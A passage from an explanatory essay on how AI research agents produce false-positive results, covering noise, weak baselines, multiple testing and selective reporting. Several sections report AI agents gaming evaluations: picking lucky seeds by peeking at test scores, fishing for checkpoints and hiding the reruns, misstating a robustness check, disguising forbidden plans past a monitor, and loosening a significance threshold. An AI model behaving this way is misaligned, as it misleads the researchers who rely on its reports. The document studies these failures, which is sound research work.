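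One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed at 3 billion parameters. Training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three seeds. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known instability that gets worse as networks get deeper. More seeds at the smaller size would probably not have revealed it.

All seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters still beat the baseline, but their order changed. Softpick, the best at the smaller size, came sixth of the seven. The baseline was run only once at the larger size, so bad luck in that run could have made all seven look better. The results support using small models to filter out bad changes, but not to choose the best one.

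An agent that judges changes only by validation loss can also badly underestimate the damage they do. For example, replacing one step of the attention calculation with a sigmoid function raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered average benchmark accuracy by 16 percentage points.

### Gains over a weak baseline

A poorly tuned baseline can produce a gain that is repeatable but misleading. Suppose the current recipe has too low a learning rate and an average loss of 3.300 nats. A new optimizer reaches 3.279, an apparent gain of 0.021. But a higher learning rate would have brought the old optimizer to 3.280, so the new one is better by only 0.001. Training both recipes with a hundred more seeds would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.021 gap.

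If the only goal is a lower loss today, the agent has still made progress. But it may credit the wrong idea and keep a complicated optimizer when changing the learning rate would have worked almost as well. The gain may also vanish when somebody uses the optimizer on a larger model that already has a good learning rate.

Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that tuning only the learning rate of a widely used AdamW baseline made training up to twice as fast for a model with about 100 million parameters. That speedup is as large as most of the claimed gains.

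Wen, Hall and colleagues then tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, one setting at a time. They accepted a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, which gave some protection against noise. After this tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair. For example, the best weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls weights toward zero, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW.

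Unequal tuning also adds selection bias, since the best-looking of 30 equally good settings will look about 0.0027 nats better than it is. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes this bias, but not the advantage of having tuned only one optimizer.

Poor tuning can also hide good ideas. In the May campaign, the agents sometimes tested a new optimizer without retuning basic settings such as the learning rate. Prime Intellect suspects they therefore gave up on some ideas too soon, including the optimizers Shampoo and SOAP in the first session. SOAP was later in both agents' final recipes.

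Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling. This is risky because Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate falls, so an optimizer that is behind halfway through may finish ahead.

Faulty scoring can mislead an agent in the same repeatable way, and repeating the runs with new seeds does not correct it. Hugging Face had an agent search for better training data for a model that answers questions about images. On a set of science questions, one recipe scored 64.6% and the baseline 69.2%. The agent then found that the grader rejected a correct letter if a blank line and an explanation followed it. With the grader fixed, the recipe scored 77.6% and the baseline 76.0%.

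### Larger models and longer training

Even after fair tuning, the advantage of new optimizers shrank as models grew. Wen, Hall and colleagues measured speedups of up to 1.4 times for models with about 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size, the new optimizers' lower loss no longer improved benchmark results. After the longest training runs, the average score was 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. A formula fitted to the results predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with a standard amount of training data.

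Muon began in the nanoGPT speedrun, and METR points out that much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were trained with it. Their developers evidently thought it was worth using, though adoption alone doesn't show how much it helped. METR expects that methods whose benefits grow with scale will transfer to larger models, and that tricks that only help small models won't.

Longer training can also change which recipe is best. The agent at Hugging Face ran 19 experiments of about 38 hours each. In one, the model trained for 3.66 passes over 3 million examples and scored 3.6% above the baseline. A similar recipe with more than 8.3 million distinct examples scored 4.9% above the baseline. The agent concluded that adding distinct examples was worth little. Hugging Face warns that this finding may not hold with ten times as much training, because the model would then make about 37 passes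 over the smaller set.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on an AI safety problem, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which are often wrong. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning known methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

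The agents could request scores on the test data without limit, and some used this to pick lucky seeds. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. The score of 0.97 may therefore include some luck.

Tests on other datasets are better evidence. Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two of the methods the agents had developed on chat data to math and coding, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method worked on both datasets, while the other worked on math but failed on coding. The second method relied on the strong model's own untrained judgments, which were much less accurate for code, so its failure looks more like poor transfer than an unlucky run.

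The production test used a different method, which estimates how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be correct and had scored 0.78 in the original experiments. With Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Anthropic's production training system, its best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Even that gain is probably slightly overstated, because it comes from the best of several configurations.

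The best method still worked on new datasets, but there is no evidence yet that any of the methods help at production scale. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they elicited the larger model's judgments poorly, and that a better way of asking for them might work. Useless parts in the methods are a less likely explanation for the production-scale result, because the agents had usually tested their methods by removing parts during the search.

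### Amazon's book recommendations

Amazon researchers ran autoresearch for twelve weeks on two book recommendation systems. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 220 experiments, some taking up to 19 hours on several GPUs.

The first system finds similar books. Its score is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books most similar to an earlier purchase. Engineers had reached 3.79% after four weeks of work. The agents' best model reached 6.90%, or 1.82 times as much, but only on the most favorable of 11 evaluation dates. Its average across all 11 was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the engineers' score.

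Almost a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared. Both ratios use the same baseline figure of 3.79%, so they don't show whether the older model would also have done better or worse on other dates. Testing one trained model on more dates doesn't show how much the result would vary with a new seed, though noise between training runs is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

The second system sorts books into groups and subgroups. The agent raised the score for similarity within groups from 0.348 to 0.735. Chandran and colleagues retested the main design choices on a larger dataset before keeping them, and the best score barely changed (0.692 compared with 0.691). However, the agent had also found that it could raise the score by creating many tiny groups, which made the result useless for browsing. The researchers added limits to prevent this, but none of the 15 search runs met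 all three of their targets for usable groups.

Neither score measures what customers do when they see the recommendations. The gains held up in further offline tests, but trials with real customers were still underway when the paper came out. *RecEvolve* (2026) reports that an agent working on another large recommendation system found changes that did improve its performance with real users.

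## How automated research at scale could fill results with false positives

An organization with enough GPUs can run hundreds of campaigns like the main example at once. If every campaign has the same mix of ideas and the same test, the share of accepted changes that are real stays at 21%. But running more campaigns usually changes both. Agents may test each idea with fewer runs, run out of good ideas, repeat each other's experiments or report only their successes.

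### More ideas, fewer runs each

Suppose the organization can do 8,000 training runs. As before, 2% of the ideas lower the loss by 0.0026 nats, the rest have no effect on it, and the agents accept any change that passes a test at the 5% significance level.

| Ideas tested | Runs per idea | Real changes accepted | Useless changes accepted | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 20 | 49 | 29% |
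| 2,000 | 4 | 40 | 98 | 29% |
| 4,000 | 2 | 71 | 196 | 26% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 102 | 392 | 21% |

Testing eight times as many ideas finds five times as many real improvements but lets through eight times as many useless changes. The number of runs per idea matters more when the gains are smaller. If each real improvement is worth only 0.0013 nats, the share of accepted changes that are real falls from 26% with eight runs to 10% with one.

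Agents are likely to end up near the bottom of this table, because they can come up with another idea with almost no effort. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a similar problem in A/B testing. Analysts' working hours used to limit how many comparisons a company made, and agents have removed that limit. The company now audits finished sessions for signs that someone searched for a significant result or extended a test after seeing the data.

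### When good ideas become rarer

The share of good ideas may fall as agents use up the obvious ones. It fell sharply over the rounds of Hu and Tang's loops. The table shows how a similar decline affects the main example. For confirmation, every change that passes the 5% screen gets eight fresh runs and a 1% test.

| Real changes per 1,000 ideas | Share real after the screen | Share real after confirmation | Runs per confirmed real change |
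|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 96% | 120 |
| 10 | 11% | 93% | 230 |
| 5 | 6% | 87% | 450 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 56% | 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 39% | 4,400 |

Without confirmation, false positives outnumber real improvements when fewer than about one idea in 14 is good. Confirmation lowers that threshold to about one in 1,300. But as good ideas become rarer, the agents have to do much more work to find each real improvement, so a campaign can become uneconomic long before its results become unreliable.

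McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of science. In their model, reliability depends most on the false positive rate and the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Replication gradually separates true hypotheses from false ones, but whatever makes the first results unreliable also affects the replications.

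### How much compute to spend on confirmation

An organization that only screens ideas should move some of its compute to confirmation. The table shows the two-stage design that uses the least compute in each of four cases. Every idea gets one screening run, and the confirmation test is strict enough that only 5% of confirmed changes are false positives.

| True gain (nats) | Real changes per 1,000 ideas | Gain needed to pass the screen (nats) | Confirmation runs per change | Share of compute for confirmation | Total runs per real change |
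|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 20 | 0.0019 | 4 | 26% | 100 |
| 0.0026 | 2 | 0.0021 | 6 | 25% | 1,050 |
| 0.0013 | 20 | 0.0018 | 14 | 55% | 370 |
| 0.0013 | 2 | 0.0020 | 20 | 57% | 4,400 |

The best split of compute between screening and confirmation depends mainly on the size of the real gains. About a quarter should go to confirmation when real improvements are twice the run noise, and more than half when they are no larger than the noise. The split stays about the same when good ideas are rarer, because the stricter test this requires takes only a few more runs per change, and the agents also have more ideas to screen.

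In the first case, 10,000 runs would confirm about 100 real improvements and five useless changes. Using all 10,000 runs for screening with a 5% test would add 28 real improvements but also 485 more false positives.

### How selective reporting hides the number of tests

Suppose ten agents each test the same 1,000 ideas once, and the organization announces every change that passed for at least one agent. All 20 real changes pass. But each useless change has ten chances to pass a 5% test, and 40% of the useless changes pass at least once, so the organization also announces 393 false positives. Only 5% of the announced changes are real, but each has a p-value below 0.05, and the failed tests are in other agents' logs.

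Agents may often duplicate each other's work. Prime Intellect found in August that almost all the models it tested had similar ideas. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) warns that agents sharing an environment without rules tend to repeat work and follow one another.

Ioannidis derived the same effect for teams of scientists. In his example, if one team tests a genetic variant and finds a link to schizophrenia, the chance that the link is real is 12 in 10,000. If ten teams test the variant and one of them finds a link, the chance falls to 1.5 in 10,000. In 2005, he cited AI methods as an example of research where the methods are still experimental and people report only the "best" results.

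If the organization looked at all ten agents' runs and accepted only changes that passed for at least four agents, it would accept about 19 real changes and one useless one. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) worked out the general formula in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a response to Ioannidis. They warn that replication helps only if the studies have enough power and researchers report the failures too. They cite a survey of links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

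Outsiders often can't count an AI system's failures, because code alone doesn't show how many times somebody ran it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released seeds or a record of what the agent did.

Human researchers may also be reporting fewer negative results. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) found that claims of no effect fell sharply in the scientific literature after ChatGPT's release. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, but none of the language models tested in the study proposed a null hypothesis without prompting.

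### Bias that stricter tests can't remove

The calculations so far assume that agents make no mistakes except through chance. Ioannidis also considered bias, which he measured with a number u. This is the share of results that should have counted as failures but that someone reports as successes anyway, for example after an undisclosed second try. In a 2007 reply to critics, Ioannidis gave the best share of real findings that is possible when the test itself makes no errors:

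maximum share real = 1 − u/(R + u)

Here R is the ratio of real to useless ideas, which is 20/980 in the main example. If u is 1%, about ten useless changes get through regardless of the test, so at most 67% of accepted changes can be real. With the confirmation procedure described above, which misses seven of the real changes, that share is 96% when u is zero, 55% when u is 1%, and 12% when u is 10%.

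Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that Ioannidis's model makes it almost impossible for any study to provide strong evidence. The objection is partly right for training changes, because some kinds of bias can produce only small gains. The best of 100 reruns of a useless change beats the baseline by about 2.5 noise units, so picking the best rerun is unlikely to explain a gain of ten units, but leaked test answers can produce a gain of any size.

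An organization can measure its own bias by running its whole research procedure on cases where there is nothing to find and counting how often the result still looks convincing, as Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) recommend in *Phantom Evidence*. For training changes, a team could mix in 100 edits known to have no effect, such as renaming a variable. If agents report 15 of them as improvements under a 5% test, about five would be expected by chance, and the other ten probably come from bias. This works only if the agents can't recognize the fake changes.

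### How AI-scientist systems choose what to report

An AI-scientist system takes a research question, runs experiments and writes a paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose results by their test scores. A researcher should choose a method using training and validation scores and use the test set only once, at the end.

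The experiment had three steps:

1. Luo and colleagues took five candidate results from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. The ranking was the same for training, validation and test scores.
2. They reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged.
3. They asked each system to pick a candidate from the original set and from the altered set, 200 times each.

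A system that ignored test scores would make about the same choices both times. The table shows how often each system picked the candidates with the best and worst validation scores.

| System | Candidate picked | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on validation | 82% | 31.5% |
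| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on validation | 0% | 49% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. The experiment doesn't show how much this inflates the results in a typical paper, because the conflict between validation and test scores was artificial. Both systems also used models that are now old, but a better model would not necessarily fix the problem, because the fault is in the systems' design, which shows test scores to the component that picks the winner.

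A reader of the finished paper has little chance of noticing this kind of selection. Luo and colleagues tested whether another language model could detect it in a set of projects, half of which contained it. The model was right 53.5% of the time from the paper alone, which is close to chance, and 70% of the time with the logs and code.

Newer agents also misreport their work. *RIDAR* (2026), a study of research integrity in AI agents, collected 3,964 problems, of which 1,541 involved manipulated reporting. In one case, an agent combined several image classifiers and checked its choice by repeating the selection on 40 random resamples of the data. It reported that the chosen classifiers appeared in more than 90% of the resamples, but only one did. Two others appeared in 62.5% and 55%, and the agent had added a fourth after the check without testing it.

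### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a much larger search with stronger protections. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents competed on a shared leaderboard but never saw the test questions.

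A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

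With a u of 2.4%, at most 46% of the findings in the main example would be real. The damage here was much smaller because most of the cheating failed and the monitor caught these cases. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The leaderboard scores are too high even without cheating. Each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods, and if those methods had all been equally good, the best would have scored about 2.65 standard deviations of noise above its true performance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison with ideas from 28 human researchers, who couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

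The held-out results are much stronger evidence. For all ten behaviors, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. If the methods did nothing, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries. Chen and colleagues then chose a method for each behavior by its held-out score and tested it in new conversations written by an AI auditor. The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every test. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

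These results show that the methods work as a whole, but individual parts may still be useless. The methods became more complex during each search, and the more complex ones scored higher. But among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score was weaker or reversed. This could be because agents added parts that did nothing while improving the methods in other ways.

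The study also shows how a noisy test can miss harm. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On a 200-prompt test of instruction following, all ten winning methods lowered the score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each passed because the test could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten scores fell.

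### What agents claimed in InnovationEval

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found a larger gap between claims and results in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way to improve a trained model. Epoch compared the models' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

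Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. This fell to 15% after Epoch removed improvements that didn't come from the method and accounted for its slower training, so only part of the drop is a correction for luck. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only briefly, and only for some of the scores. Sol's report didn't mention them. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of errors in papers by AI agents, calls this selective reporting because the numbers came from real runs.

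According to *Beyond fabrication*, the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately. This is especially misleading because averaging over datasets reduces noise but not the bias from selection. Suppose an agent trains a useless method four times and reports the best of the four scores on each of nine datasets. Each reported score is, on average, about one standard deviation of the noise too high, and so is the average of all nine. If the noise is independent across datasets, a reader who assumes one run per dataset will see a gain of about three standard errors, which a useless method would reach by chance in about 1 in 1,000 such single-run comparisons.

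InnovationEval shows that a capable model may recognize that reruns inflate a score and do them anyway. It covers one task and very few runs, so it can't show how often agents do this.

### Reasons to expect better

Automated research also has an advantage over human research in that an agent's software can save every run, including failures that a human might never write up, so a correction for multiple testing can use the true number of tests. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a robot-navigation project in which agents record a prediction and an outcome for every experiment on a card they can't change later. Chen and colleagues likewise had agents describe each method in a short paper before training, then froze the text.

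Agents can also repeat their own searches without remembering the first result, which a human researcher can't do. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes running an agent again on many random parts of a dataset to measure how often it chooses an analysis because the result looks good, then correcting the reported result for that tendency. However, repeating a search over training changes would take many new training runs, so the method is more practical for data analysis.

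Many agents already handle noise well. In most of the runs in Prime Intellect's August study, the agent itself measured the run-to-run noise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the complete logs of two projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents in those projects started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence was negative.

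*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told two coding agents to pick the defensible analysis whose result was closest to a given hypothesis. The share of estimates that showed a significant negative effect rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, but neither rise was clearly more than chance. One agent sometimes changed its written verdict instead, in one case by loosening the significance threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

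*Inference after coding agents* points out that such restraint is useful but doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. The restraint also depends on the task. The agents in InnovationEval had to beat a baseline, which gave them a reason to look for scores that were high by chance.

Better judgment about what to test could help more than honesty. If agents raised the share of good ideas in the main example from 2% to 10%, the share of changes passing the 5% screen that are real would rise from 21% to 59% without any extra runs. Confirmation would then raise that share above 99%.

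### A society of 936 agents

The largest test of these advantages is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 study by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. In most of their experiments, the agents trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters. They shared a preprint server and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them.

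Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own claims, making 32 corrections in all before the studies came out. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Once agents received equal credit for negative and positive results, they cited both equally often. This suggests that the rewards in a research system affect selective reporting at least as much as the model does.

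The agents found errors best when they examined or ran code. The editor of a journal the agents founded read the code of three submissions and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the correct answers, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answers. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

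Referees that read only the text were much less useful. They noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. The major criticisms overturned a study's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and the minor ones in 24 of 120.

Agents also recalculated main findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the agents reported their numbers accurately, but it doesn't rule out the winner's curse, because recalculating a lucky score from the same files gives the same score. Only new training runs can show that it was luck.

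The agents were worse at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect. In the main example, a real improvement fails the single-run screen 36% of the time, so an agent that reasons this way would permanently discard seven of the 20 good changes.

### Later experiments built on false positives

Agents tune each accepted change, combine it with other changes and test it on larger models. In the main example, 49 of the 62 accepted changes are useless, so if each accepted change leads to 50 further runs, about 2,450 of 3,100 runs are wasted. Confirming all 62 first takes about 500 runs and removes nearly all the useless ones. Confirmation therefore reduces the total number of runs if it saves more than about ten per useless change.

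A single larger test can use much more GPU time than that. One run of Karpathy's improved recipe on his leaderboard takes 1.8 hours on eight GPUs, as much as about 170 five-minute runs on one GPU.

False positives can also make the next set of ideas worse. Suppose an agent gets new ideas by extending changes it has already accepted, and an extension works 10% of the time if the original change was a real improvement but 1% of the time if it was useless. If 21% of the accepted changes are real improvements, the next 1,000 ideas contain about 29 good ones. If the agent had confirmed its changes first, so that 96% were real, they would contain about 97.

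Many agents can make the same mistake at once. In the 936-agent study's controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. An early leader on a noisy leaderboard probably owes part of its position to luck. Sharing results can also help. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading each other's findings on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement, though they ran each version of the experiment only once.

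### Measured gains and the speed of AI progress

A company might estimate how fast its agents are improving its models by adding up the gains in their logs. In the main example, the measured gains of the 62 accepted changes add up to 0.174 nats, while the true total is 0.033. The measured gains from 20 such campaigns would add up to about 3.5 nats, more than the loss of 3.28 that speedrun entrants have to reach.

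This exaggeration grows as agents test more ideas, so the company can't use the sum to compare one month with another. Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas in one month and 10,000 in the next, and each batch contains 20 real improvements. The logged gains for the second month would add up to 1.38 nats, about eight times the first month's total, even though the true gain is the same in both months.

A model can get worse while the log shows steady progress. Hu and Tang describe an extreme case in which every proposal is equally harmful. In the example's units, suppose each change raises the loss by 0.0005 nats, and the agent tests ten per round and keeps the best if it beats a well-measured baseline. The agent will keep a change in almost every round. After 100 rounds, the logged gains total 0.15 nats, but the loss has risen by 0.05. Testing only one proposal per round would do less harm, raising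 the loss by less than 0.02.

To avoid this error, a company can train new models with the original and latest recipes, using several new seeds for each, and compare them on text the agents have never used. Comparing the compute each recipe needs to reach the same loss then measures the speedup directly. Karpathy's 11% reduction in time to GPT-2 is a measurement of this kind.
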